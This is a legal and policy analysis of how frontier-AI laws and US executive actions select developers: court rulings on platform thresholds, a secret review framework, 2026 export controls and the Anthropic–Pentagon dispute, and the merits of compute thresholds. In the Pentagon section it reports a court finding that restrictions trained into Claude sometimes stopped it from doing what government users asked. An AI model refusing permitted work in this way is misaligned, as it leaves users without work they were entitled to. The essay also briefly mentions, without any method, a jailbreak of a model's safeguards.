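Section 19a of Germany's competition act, in force since January 2021, is probably the nearest German equivalent of a frontier AI law. The Federal Cartel Office first decides whether a company has "paramount significance for competition across markets", based on factors such as its finances, its data and its influence over other businesses. If so, the office can prohibit the company from engaging in certain practices. The office made this finding about Amazon in July 2022, and Amazon appealed to the Federal Court of Justice.

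In *KVB 56/22* (2024), the Bundesgerichtshof ruled against Amazon. The judges acknowledged that section 19a was meant for a very small circle of companies. They held that the office need not show that Amazon had harmed competition or was about to, since the first step assesses what a company can do rather than what it has done. Frontier AI laws likewise impose duties on firms because of the harm they could cause.

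The court did not address article 19(1) in the constitutional part of its ruling. It held that restricting Amazon's freedom to do business was justified because digital markets tend to concentrate quickly and smaller competitors need protection. It added that the finding that section 19a applies to Amazon was a light burden, since it imposed no duties by itself. The objection that section 19a is a single-case law would probably have failed anyway, because the section describes a type of company and others can grow into it.

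Another part of the ruling seems to point the other way. An EU directive requires member states to notify the European Commission before they adopt rules "of a general nature" on online services. Amazon argued that Germany should have notified section 19a, but the court said the section was not general in this sense because, despite its abstract wording, it depended on features of particular companies and did not treat all providers alike. A rule can therefore be general under article 19(1), because parliament did not fix its targets in advance, but not under the directive, because it covers only a few providers. Much of the dispute over narrow AI rules comes from confusing these two meanings.

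### EU court rulings on platform thresholds

The Basic Law gives companies little help against the EU's AI Act, because courts judge the Act under EU law. The EU treaties say that a regulation has "general application", but judges have long read this phrase broadly. In *Zuckerfabrik Watenstedt v. Council* (1968), the Court of Justice held that a measure can be a regulation even if the people it affects can be identified, provided that it applies because of an objective situation. Companies therefore rely on two other principles. Equal treatment forbids the EU to treat comparable situations differently, or different situations alike, without an objective reason. Legal certainty requires rules clear enough for people to know their duties.

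TikTok's owner tried the first of these against its designation as a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act. The act presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it offers the same service in at least three member states and has either a market value of at least €75 billion or at least €7.5 billion in yearly EU revenue for three years. That service must also have had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU in each of the last three years. A company that meets these thresholds can still argue that it should not count as a gatekeeper.

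ByteDance agreed that it met the thresholds but said that most of its market value came from China and that its EU revenue was low. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2024), the judges replied that its market value and its many European users showed its financial strength and its potential to earn money from those users. A worldwide figure can therefore justify a rule about a local market, and American states could defend their revenue test the same way.

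ByteDance's equal treatment claim was that the Commission had rejected its arguments that were not based on figures while accepting such arguments from other companies. It did not argue that the thresholds themselves were discriminatory. In *Case T‑1077/23* (2024), the General Court of the European Union answered that the Commission must assess each company individually, and that the other decisions concerned different kinds of service. ByteDance had not explained why those services were comparable to a social network. The company has appealed, according to eucrim's *Case T-1077/23*.

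Zalando, a German fashion retailer, challenged the threshold itself. The EU's Digital Services Act puts its heaviest duties, such as risk assessments, on online platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Zalando sells its own stock and also hosts other sellers, and only the hosting makes it a platform under the act. It therefore counted about 30 million users, while the European Commission counted more than 83 million.

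Zalando argued that the lack of a clear and consistent counting method led to unequal treatment, and that the rules violated legal certainty and proportionality. The argument about counting had some force, because the act lets the Commission set a method and it had not done so when it designated the company in April 2023. The General Court dismissed the case in September 2025. According to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, the Commission could count all of Zalando's users because the company could not separate those who had seen other sellers' products from those who had not.

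That reasoning could matter for the compute threshold in the AI Act. If a developer keeps poor records of its compute, regulators might also be allowed to assume the higher figure, though no court has decided this.

Amazon also made an equal treatment argument, but its complaint was partly that the EU had treated different companies alike. According to eucrim, Amazon said that the Digital Services Act was designed for platforms that spread information and earn money from advertising, while its store only sells goods. The General Court rejected this in November 2025, reasoning that marketplaces can also spread dangerous or illegal products and that the legislature could reasonably think the danger grows with the number of people exposed. The 45 million figure equals 10% of the EU's population, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *DSA* (2025).

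Amazon also relied on its rights to property, to free expression and to conduct a business. The judges accepted that the act could interfere with its fundamental rights but held that the interference was justified, according to BEUC (2025), a consumer organisation that joined the case on the Commission's side. Amazon and Zalando said they would appeal.

These rulings suggest that an attack on the AI Act's compute threshold would be difficult. EU judges allow the legislature wide discretion in technical matters and do not expect a threshold to be exact. A challenger would have a better chance if it could show that training compute no longer tracks the risks the act is meant to control, because the judges relied on a connection between a platform's size and the harm it could cause.

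### Discrimination by nationality

Governments sometimes complain that a threshold is neutral on paper but mainly affects foreign companies, an argument that companies cannot easily make in court. The leading example is France's 2019 digital services tax, which took 3% of the revenue that companies earned in France from online advertising and from platforms that connect users. It applied only to companies with at least €750 million in such revenue worldwide and €25 million in France.

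The US Trade Representative, who handles American trade disputes, investigated the tax under section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the US government respond to foreign practices that are discriminatory or unreasonable and burden American commerce. The investigators concluded in December 2019 that the tax discriminated against American companies. They expected most of the companies that paid it to be American and hardly any to be French. They also noted that it covered services that American companies dominated, and that French politicians had called it the "GAFA tax" after Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon.

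France replied that the tax ignored nationality and would also apply to Chinese and European companies. The US planned 25% tariffs on about $1.3 billion of French goods, including cosmetics and handbags. It suspended them before collecting any and dropped them in 2021 as part of a wider tax agreement.

The American government was deciding its own complaint, so its finding was not neutral, but it applied a tougher test than any court discussed here. Constitutional courts usually look more favorably on a law if new companies can enter the class it covers. In a trade dispute this helps much less if the likely newcomers are also foreign. The test can also count too many laws as discriminatory, because if most of the largest companies in an industry are American, almost any rule about size will fall mostly on Americans.

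American officials have since made similar complaints about the EU's digital rules, and the history of the Digital Markets Act gives them some evidence. The Commission first proposed thresholds of €6.5 billion in revenue and €65 billion in market value, and legislators raised them. Andreas Schwab, who led the European Parliament's work on the act, told the *Financial Times* in 2021 that the rules should focus on the largest companies, and that the EU should not add a European one just to please President Joe Biden. By 2024 the Commission had designated seven gatekeepers: five American companies, ByteDance, and the Dutch travel company Booking.

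After Zalando lost its case, a Commission spokesperson said that the judgment confirmed the non-discriminatory nature of the Digital Services Act, according to European Interest's *Fashion retailer Zalando loses EU court battle*. The judgment is fair evidence of how the Commission applies the act. It is weaker evidence of why legislators chose the thresholds, and no evidence about the Digital Markets Act, which applies to a different list of companies.

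The American objections now extend to AI. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance criticised European regulation of American technology companies and warned that too much regulation could kill the AI industry. In August 2025 President Donald Trump threatened tariffs on countries with digital taxes or digital market rules, which he said were designed to harm American technology. The Trade Representative's office repeated the accusation of discrimination in December 2025 and named European companies it might restrict in return.

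The AI Act is harder to attack on this ground than the French tax was. Its main threshold is based on a technical feature of a model rather than on revenue or on kinds of service that American companies dominate. The act also applies to European developers. The French company Mistral has probably trained a model above 10^25 FLOP, and it was on the Trade Representative's list.

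## What if officials choose the firm case by case?

The thresholds in the AI Act and the state laws may be crude, but companies can look them up. In 2026 the US government often acted without a published threshold. Officials restricted exports of one developer's models, asked another to hold back a launch and barred a company from defence work. Each decision was about one company alone.

A company that officials have singled out needs different legal arguments from one that objects to a statute, because the ban on bills of attainder generally binds only legislatures. In *Joint Anti-Fascist Refugee Committee v. McGrath* (1951), the Supreme Court considered a challenge by groups that the Attorney General had listed as Communist without a hearing. Five justices sided with the groups, but only Hugo Black thought the list was a bill of attainder. The other four relied on the lack of a hearing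 or on the limits of the Attorney General's authority.

Companies still use both of those arguments. Due process usually requires the government to notify someone and hear their side before taking away their liberty or property. Administrative law lets a court set aside an agency's decision if the agency exceeded its powers or had no reasonable basis. The main statute, the Administrative Procedure Act, does not cover the president personally, so firms sue the agencies that carry out his orders. A company can also argue that officials punished it for its speech.

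Equal protection is a weaker claim than it seems for a firm that officials have singled out. In *Engquist v. Oregon Department of Agriculture* (2008), the Supreme Court refused to let a public employee sue as a "class of one". It reasoned that some decisions depend on individual judgment, so unequal results are unavoidable, much as a traffic officer cannot stop every speeding driver. Grace Olech could sue because her village had applied a clear standard to her neighbours. If the government never publishes a standard, a developer has no such basis for comparison.

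### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), as the order is titled in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to create a classified benchmark, a set of tests of how well an AI model can carry out cyber operations, and to design a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence service, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

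Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government can also choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure get early access and can strengthen their defences.

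This threshold is harder for a company to predict than one of 10^26 FLOP, because the company cannot run a classified test. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order does not define a covered frontier model. The NSA may well apply one rule to every developer, but developers cannot read it, so the fault in Fuller's terms is an unpublished rule rather than a lack of rules.

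The administration's written position is that it does not approve releases. Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in that section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This provision covers only section 3, so it does not restrain officials who use another power, such as export controls. Under section 5(c), the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue over a breach.

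### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. An official confirmed this two days later but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*.

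Some details came out after officials met large technology companies on 4 August. The plan would exempt lower-cost "open" models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). By September a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups was asking the White House to publish the text. Open-source developers had largely missed the preview that bigger companies got, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). Some firms could therefore learn about the rule before their competitors did.

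The text was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a de facto licensing system. Conner listed basic questions that outsiders could not answer, including which models the framework covers and whether a participating developer may share a model with foreign governments. As of early December 2026, the text is not known to have been published.

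### The June interventions

About two weeks after Trump signed the order, the administration imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without waiting for the framework. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes the events that led to this. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had reportedly told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about a jailbreak in Fable 5, a way to get past the model's safeguards. Senior officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the models, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, arguing that a narrow jailbreak did not justify withdrawing them.

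Export controls usually keep technology away from foreigners, but these controls affected Americans too. Anthropic said it could not block foreign users and its own foreign employees in real time, so it shut off public access to both models everywhere. Legion LegalTech, a firm with developers in Canada, sued the government. Four House members from both parties wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to ask what law he was relying on. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, criticized officials for deciding company by company who got the newest model, with "No law. No process. No oversight."

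White House officials first said that Anthropic could release the models again only if it guaranteed that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of its frontier models. Security experts doubted that any developer could meet this condition. On 26 June the Commerce Department let about 100 vetted American companies, federal agencies and national laboratories use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it dropped the controls altogether. By then Anthropic had blocked the jailbreak. In his letter to Anthropic, Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider if the company broke its commitments.

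On 24 June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government wanted the company to release GPT-5.6 to a short list of trusted partners first, and would approve access "customer by customer" during the preview. The request followed talks with the White House Offices of the National Cyber Director and of Science and Technology Policy, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). Stan writes that the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI had not planned any limits, and Altman told staff that a restricted release was not the company's preferred approach. In mid-July the administration was still deciding which companies could use new Anthropic and OpenAI models, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026).

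These reports are hard to reconcile with section 3(c), which says the order requires nobody's approval. Both can be true in a narrow sense, because the government asked OpenAI rather than ordering it, and restricted Anthropic under other powers. But OpenAI received its request while a competitor's models were offline for refusing a similar one, and few companies would have considered that request optional. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court judged supposed advice by its substance rather than its label. A Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of titles it thought unsuitable for the young and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution, and the Court treated this as censorship.

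Neither company was in a good position to test the point in court. A developer that complies with a request has no order to challenge. Anthropic did face a formal restriction, but if the Commerce Department imposed it under the main export control statute, passed in 2018, the company could not have challenged it under the Administrative Procedure Act, because Congress exempted decisions made under that statute. The controls were also gone within weeks, which would probably have ended any lawsuit. Dean Ball, the main author of the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, who was about to join OpenAI, said the requirements for approval changed constantly and were always secret, "even to the administration itself".

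### The orders against law firms

Courts have reviewed presidential orders against named firms most fully in four cases brought by law firms. In 2025 Trump signed executive orders against law firms associated with his political rivals. The orders suspended the lawyers' security clearances, restricted their access to federal buildings and officials, and made government contractors disclose whether they had hired the firms, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders*. Some firms made deals with the administration to avoid these penalties. Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey sued, and each won in the federal trial court in Washington.

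The judges had unusually clear evidence of motive. In the WilmerHale case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) quoted Trump's remark that there were "a lot of law firms that we're going to be going after". Judge John Bates, in *Jenner & Block LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2025), described the orders as aimed at firms that had not bowed to the administration's political orthodoxy. In the Perkins Coie case, Judge Beryl Howell found violations of free speech, due process and equal protection. Her equal protection ruling shows that such a claim can still succeed when a president singles out a firm by name because of hostility toward it. The ruling would help an AI developer less, because the government could plausibly say it was worried about the developer's product.

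On 2 March 2026 the Justice Department told the D.C. Circuit that it would drop its appeals over the orders against law firms, then changed its mind, and the court let it continue. The department's lawyers argue that judges cannot tell the president what to say or "how to handle national security clearances", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOJ Fights to Revive Big Law Orders After Reversal*. Three judges heard the appeals on 14 May. One former government lawyer thought the clearances were among the few issues the department might win, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders*. No ruling on the appeals is known.

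### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the closest precedent for AI. American defence agencies had used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024 under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

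On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he said, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude on his terms. Congress created the supply chain risk label to keep sabotaged technology out of military systems. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation and banned military contractors from doing any business with the company.

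Two courts reviewed the Pentagon's actions under different statutes and reached opposite results. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She held that officials had retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it a hearing and acted without a reasonable basis. Section 3252 concerns sabotage by "an adversary", and it gave Hegseth no power to stop contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated matters. The Pentagon's only rationale was in a four-page memo written after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. In it, officials complained that Anthropic had become hostile "through the press". Lin's ruling permanently blocked the designation but left the department free to choose another supplier by lawful means, according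 to the government technology news site MeriTalk.

The Pentagon had also excluded Claude under section 4713, a 2018 procurement law that sends challenges straight to the D.C. Circuit. On 25 September that court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had good reason to see a risk. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, those restrictions had sometimes stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, and the two sides had disagreed over whether the contract barred Claude's use in a military operation abroad. The majority rejected the free speech claim because the department had acted on Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term, not on its views about regulation. It rejected the due process claim because the department had promptly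 explained its decision and let the company respond.

The rulings differ partly because the statutes do. Section 4713 covers sabotage or other manipulation by "any person", not just by an adversary. The judges also disagreed about the facts. Lin found that Anthropic could not alter Claude or switch it off once the Pentagon had installed it. She treated the refusals, which affected the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, as a problem that Anthropic had helped to fix in the ordinary commercial version.

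The record on motive partly supports each court. Lin relied heavily on timing, since the penalties came a day after Amodei's public statement. But Hegseth had set that deadline before Amodei made the statement, and his condition was about contract terms, which supports the D.C. Circuit's reading. However, the contract dispute does not explain why Hegseth tried to cut Anthropic off from contractors' purely civilian business, or why the official who wrote the memo emailed Amodei on 4 March, a day after the formal designation, to say the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

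Claude therefore remains excluded under section 4713, while the wider ban is blocked. The government had appealed Lin's earlier temporary order to the Ninth Circuit, which paused the case until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Anthropic was weighing its options after its defeat, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, objected in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling stretches the idea of a supply chain risk and leaves contractors unsure where they stand.

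The Pentagon could have made the same choice with a general rule. Its January 2026 policy already required the "any lawful use" term in every AI contract, and in a June memorandum the president told national security agencies to end contracts with vendors that repeatedly limit lawful use. Many readers thought the memorandum was aimed at Anthropic, but it applies to any vendor that behaves the same way, and a competitor can read it and decide what to do.

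### Speed and secrecy against notice

Officials have a serious case for acting firm by firm. A legislature takes months to change a threshold, but a newly discovered jailbreak may need a response within days. The state AI laws are mostly about disclosure and could not have provided that response. Officials can also examine the model itself instead of guessing its capabilities from its compute. They have good reason to keep some tests secret, because a published benchmark for cyberattacks would let developers train their models to pass it and might help attackers.

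The government needs to keep the test questions secret, but not the rest of the framework. It could publish which kinds of ability it tests, who decides, how long a decision takes and how a developer can contest it. It has already discussed the framework with the large companies, so the secrecy now mainly keeps smaller developers and the public from reading it.

The need for speed justifies skipping a prior hearing better than it justifies never giving reasons. In Section 4713, Congress provided for both speed and reasons. The head of an agency must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure is reasonably available. The supplier gets notice and a chance to reply, which the agency can delay in an emergency but not omit. The supplier then has 60 days to go to court. Anthropic lost under that procedure, but it knew the charge and got a reasoned judgment. It had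 no comparable right over the June export controls, and OpenAI had none over GPT-5.6.

Equal treatment is harder to protect with procedure alone. Officials may have had good grounds to restrict Fable 5 while leaving other models on sale, but they never published their standard, so outsiders cannot check whether a rival's model would have failed it. A company that cannot point to a standard has to bargain, as Anthropic did when it made commitments to the Commerce Department and as some of the law firms did before it. The companies that bargain best may not have the safest models.

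Amodei does not object to the power itself. In June he proposed mandatory testing by outside experts that would let governments block dangerous releases, provided the process was open and based on technical facts. In July a defence bill in Congress contained a narrower fix for the Pentagon's use of its power. It would stop officials from designating an American company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026). If Congress applied that language to section 4713 as well, it would remove the main ground on which the D.C. Circuit upheld Claude's exclusion.

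## How well does training compute pick out the right developers?

Executive Order 14409 relies on a classified test that developers cannot run for themselves. A compute threshold is much easier to apply, because a developer can work out in advance whether it will cross one. For a dense model, which uses all of its parameters on every piece of text, the usual estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

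Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of words it processes during training. For each token, the model multiplies each parameter by another number and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations per parameter. Training then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more.

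### A worked example

Suppose a developer trains a dense model with a trillion parameters (10^12) on 20 trillion tokens (2 × 10^13). The total is 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, so SB 53 covers the model. With half as many tokens, the total falls to 6 × 10^25 FLOP and SB 53 no longer covers the model, although it is still well above the EU's threshold of 10^25.

Many recent models are sparse, meaning they use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. If the trillion-parameter model used a tenth of its parameters for each token, training it on the full 20 trillion tokens would take only about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

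An outsider who knows the hardware can also check the figure from chip speed and training time. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) assumes that chips reach 20% to 60% of their peak speed in training. At 40%, 100,000 of these chips would need about 35 days to train the dense model in the example. The chip is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so an outsider who guesses the wrong format can be off by a factor of two. SB 53 does not mention number formats and counts every operation equally.

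The act also counts the compute used for later changes to the model, such as fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) and reinforcement learning (which rewards a model for good answers). The model trained on half the tokens would therefore cross the threshold if its developer then used a little over 4 × 10^25 FLOP for reinforcement learning.

SB 53 counts only the compute that the developer itself has used or intends to use, according to the text in AGORA. A start-up that lightly fine-tunes another company's model therefore seems to fall outside the act, even if the original training took far more than 10^26 FLOP. The act does not specify whether to count the compute a developer uses to generate artificial training data or run experiments that fail. This could determine whether the act covers a developer close to the threshold, but it doesn't matter for most developers.

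### Strengths of a compute threshold

In 2023 the policy researchers Toner and Fist ran workshops on how to define frontier AI. They found compute attractive because it is fairly easy to define and measure, and because more compute generally makes models of the same type more capable. The largest training runs also cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so a compute threshold exempts small developers without mentioning company size.

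In September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked a group of academics for advice on frontier AI. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) points out that an early estimate of compute gives a developer time to prepare and lets the state impose duties that begin before training ends.

A compute threshold also lets officials decide which firms a law covers without judging their conduct. To show in court that SB 53 covers a developer, California would have to prove that the developer exceeded set amounts of compute and revenue, not that its managers were careless or its model dangerous. This makes it harder for officials to punish a company they dislike, and it helps distinguish SB 53 from the law in *United States v. Brown*, which presumed that members of the Communist Party were dangerous.

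The claim that outsiders can check the figure is weaker. The rules in force rely on developers to report their own compute, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out, and no government has an independent technical way to verify those reports. Bommasani and colleagues warn that letting companies decide whether they are covered can lead to widespread non-compliance, as happened with an earlier AI law in New York.

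Outside estimates can also be far off. When a developer publishes too little, Epoch AI infers the compute from the model's scores on standard tests. When it tried this method on models whose compute it already knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, which had actually used 7.9 × 10^24, so the estimate wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold. An Attorney General could get a better figure by demanding a company's records in a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to suspect the company.

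### Where 10^26 and 10^25 came from

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced the 10^26 threshold in October 2023 and required developers to report to the government on models above it. No model on the market had reached that level at the time. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was among those who recommended the figure, according to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California had already used the number in SB 1047. SB 53 kept it, along with the order's phrase "integer or floating-point operations".

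EU negotiators settled on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023. Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4, released that March, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and only a few other models had reached 10^25 by December. The EU's threshold was therefore just below the leading models of the time, while the American one was above them and would cover the next generation.

Neither figure came from research showing that danger begins at that amount of compute. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, a critique published in August 2026, says the definitions have no strong technical basis. The Center generally favours light regulation, but it is right about this. Both numbers are round powers of ten that made sense as descriptions of the industry in 2023.

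### What compute misses

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Epoch AI cites estimates that algorithms become between 1.8 and 5.3 times more efficient each year. At the slower rate, a model that needed 10^26 FLOP in 2025 would need about 1.7 × 10^25 three years later, and at the faster rate it would need less than 10^24. SB 53 would cover the 2025 model but not an equally capable one trained in 2028. It would also still cover old models that were trained inefficiently with a lot of compute.

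A developer can also start from a stronger model instead of training one from scratch. In distillation, for example, a small model learns from the answers of a larger one. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways, identified by Pistillo and Villalobos, to reach frontier abilities below a compute threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a trained model, and using more compute when the model answers questions. If a large developer distils its own model, it is still subject to SB 53, though the small model may not need a transparency report. The gap is bigger when a different company distils a frontier model through the original developer's public service. New York's original RAISE Act covered distilled models, but the March 2026 amendment dropped them.

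Some of this may be deliberate avoidance. Toner and Fist compare it to splitting up bank transactions to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold for American banks. The incentive is fairly weak under SB 53, since few companies would weaken a product to avoid publishing a safety framework. It would be stronger if the duties became expensive.

Newer models also do much of their computing after training. A reasoning model writes out many intermediate steps before it answers, and it often does better when it can work longer. Two companies could train identical models, and one could let its model work a hundred times longer on each question, but both models would have the same training compute. All the threshold rules that *Beyond Training* compares depend on training compute, and none imposes duties based on the compute a model uses to answer.

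This shift has affected which models cross the threshold. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how doubts about ever larger first training runs spread in autumn 2024 and grew after OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 to widespread disappointment. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 was trained with 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, so even that unusually large model was probably below California's threshold at first. SB 53 handles this shift better than a rule that counted only the first training run, because it also counts the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason.

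Different kinds of model also need very different amounts of compute. Epoch AI found no biology model at 10^25 FLOP, and no image generator that it believed had reached that scale by mid-2025, although some image generators were excellent. A specialised biology model might still help someone make a weapon, and Biden's order set a much lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. SB 53 has no lower threshold for biology models, and its definition of a foundation model leaves out narrow models however much compute they use.

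Despite these faults, compute is a good guide to capability when the models are of the same kind and from the same period. Epoch AI could estimate compute from test scores to within a factor of about two only because the two are related. A compute threshold therefore works best when it is new and becomes less accurate as methods change.

### How many models will cross the threshold?

A fixed threshold can quickly come to cover more models. By mid-2025, Epoch AI estimated that 33 models had reached the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and it could not rule out another 22. Less than two years earlier, only a few models had reached that level. The 33 models came from 12 developers, including the Saudi oil company Aramco.

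Two groups published forecasts in 2025 of how many models would exceed compute thresholds. Kumar and Manning (2025) started with Epoch AI's data on notable models from 2017 to 2023, modelled how developers would distribute compute among the models they released each year, and counted the models above each threshold. They forecast 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26 (both 90% ranges). They expected each year to add more of these models than the year before.

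Epoch AI began by projecting the largest training run in each year from spending on chips, the performance those chips give for their price, and how long training lasts. It then assumed that smaller runs would be spread out below the largest one roughly as they had been since 2010. It tried three scenarios, which differ in how much developers invest, how many models they release and how many of those come close to the largest. They give these totals for notable models above 10^26 FLOP:

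| Date | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| Start of 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The two forecasts are broadly consistent. Epoch AI's median forecast is 80 models at the start of 2028, which suggests a total near the top of Kumar and Manning's range a year later.

Public information from late 2026 is not enough to confirm the median of 30. Epoch AI's list of large models stops in mid-2025 and gives estimates above 10^26 FLOP for only two, xAI's Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. In September 2026 Epoch AI still named Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, as the largest known training run. It also estimated that frontier training compute was growing about fivefold a year. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so at that rate the largest run should have reached about 3 × 10^27 by September 2026.

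Growth may have slowed, but secrecy probably explains much of the gap. Companies released several leading models in 2026, including Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, but none replaced Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Epoch AI also counts a base model and its later versions as one model, so many releases can add little to its total. The true number at the end of 2026 is plausibly between the conservative estimate of 10 and the median of 30, but only the developers have the figures to confirm it.

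The forecasts count models, but SB 53 regulates companies, and one company can train many models. The number of covered firms should still grow, but more slowly than the table suggests. The first model above 10^26 FLOP appeared almost two years after the first above 10^25, so if the American threshold follows the same course as the EU's, about a dozen developers will have crossed it by the middle of 2027. Only those that also meet the revenue test will owe the full duties.

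### Should a narrow rule become broad?

A narrow rule with a fixed compute threshold gradually becomes a broad one. In some ways this helps the states in court, because newcomers show that the class is open, which makes the law look less like a bill of attainder or a special law. But it also moves the law away from its stated purpose. California's legislature said that it wanted to follow "the very most advanced" systems, and by 2030 most models above 10^26 FLOP will probably be well behind those systems.

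Whether this is a defect depends on what "frontier" means. Toner and Fist distinguish two definitions. Under the first, frontier models are those that push the limits of what AI can do, so the group has to change as the field advances. Under the second, they are all models above a certain level of risk. If a model trained with 10^26 FLOP can help someone make a nerve agent, it doesn't become safer when a rival trains a larger one, so a law based on the second definition would be working as intended if it covered 200 such models in 2030. Toner and Fist prefer the first definition, because they think the main reason to regulate is that nobody knows what the newest models can do.

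Kumar and Manning tested a threshold that rises as training runs grow, covering any model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run so far. Their median forecast is that it would cover a roughly steady 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. In Epoch AI's median scenario, 11 notable models would be within a factor of ten of the largest run in 2030.

The drawback of this stability is that a developer can no longer work out its own status. If the largest known run is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold is 5 × 10^25, but a rival's secret run of 3 × 10^27 would raise it to 3 × 10^26. A developer at 10^26 would be covered in the first case and exempt in the second, and could not tell which applied. A regulator could solve this by collecting the figures privately and publishing a new threshold once a year, in advance. A moving threshold would also release a model from regulation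 when another developer trained a much larger one, which is hard to justify if the first model is still dangerous.

### The California Report's four kinds of threshold

Bommasani and colleagues put compute in a wider comparison. They describe four kinds of threshold, each with a precedent in another field:

| Kind of threshold | Example for AI | When a developer can know its status | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
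| Developer-level | Number of employees | At any time | Businesses with up to 10 employees are partly exempt from keeping workplace injury records |
| Cost-level | Training compute | Before training, as an estimate | Plants need a permit if they could emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year |
| Model-level | Score on a test of finding software flaws | After training | Children's products may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead |
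| Impact-level | Number of commercial users | After release | EU platform rules start at 45 million monthly users |

They advise legislators to choose the kind of threshold that fits a law's purpose. A law meant to protect start-ups could use the number of employees, while a law against misuse could use tests of dangerous abilities. Legislators should then ask how early a developer can know the result, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify it.

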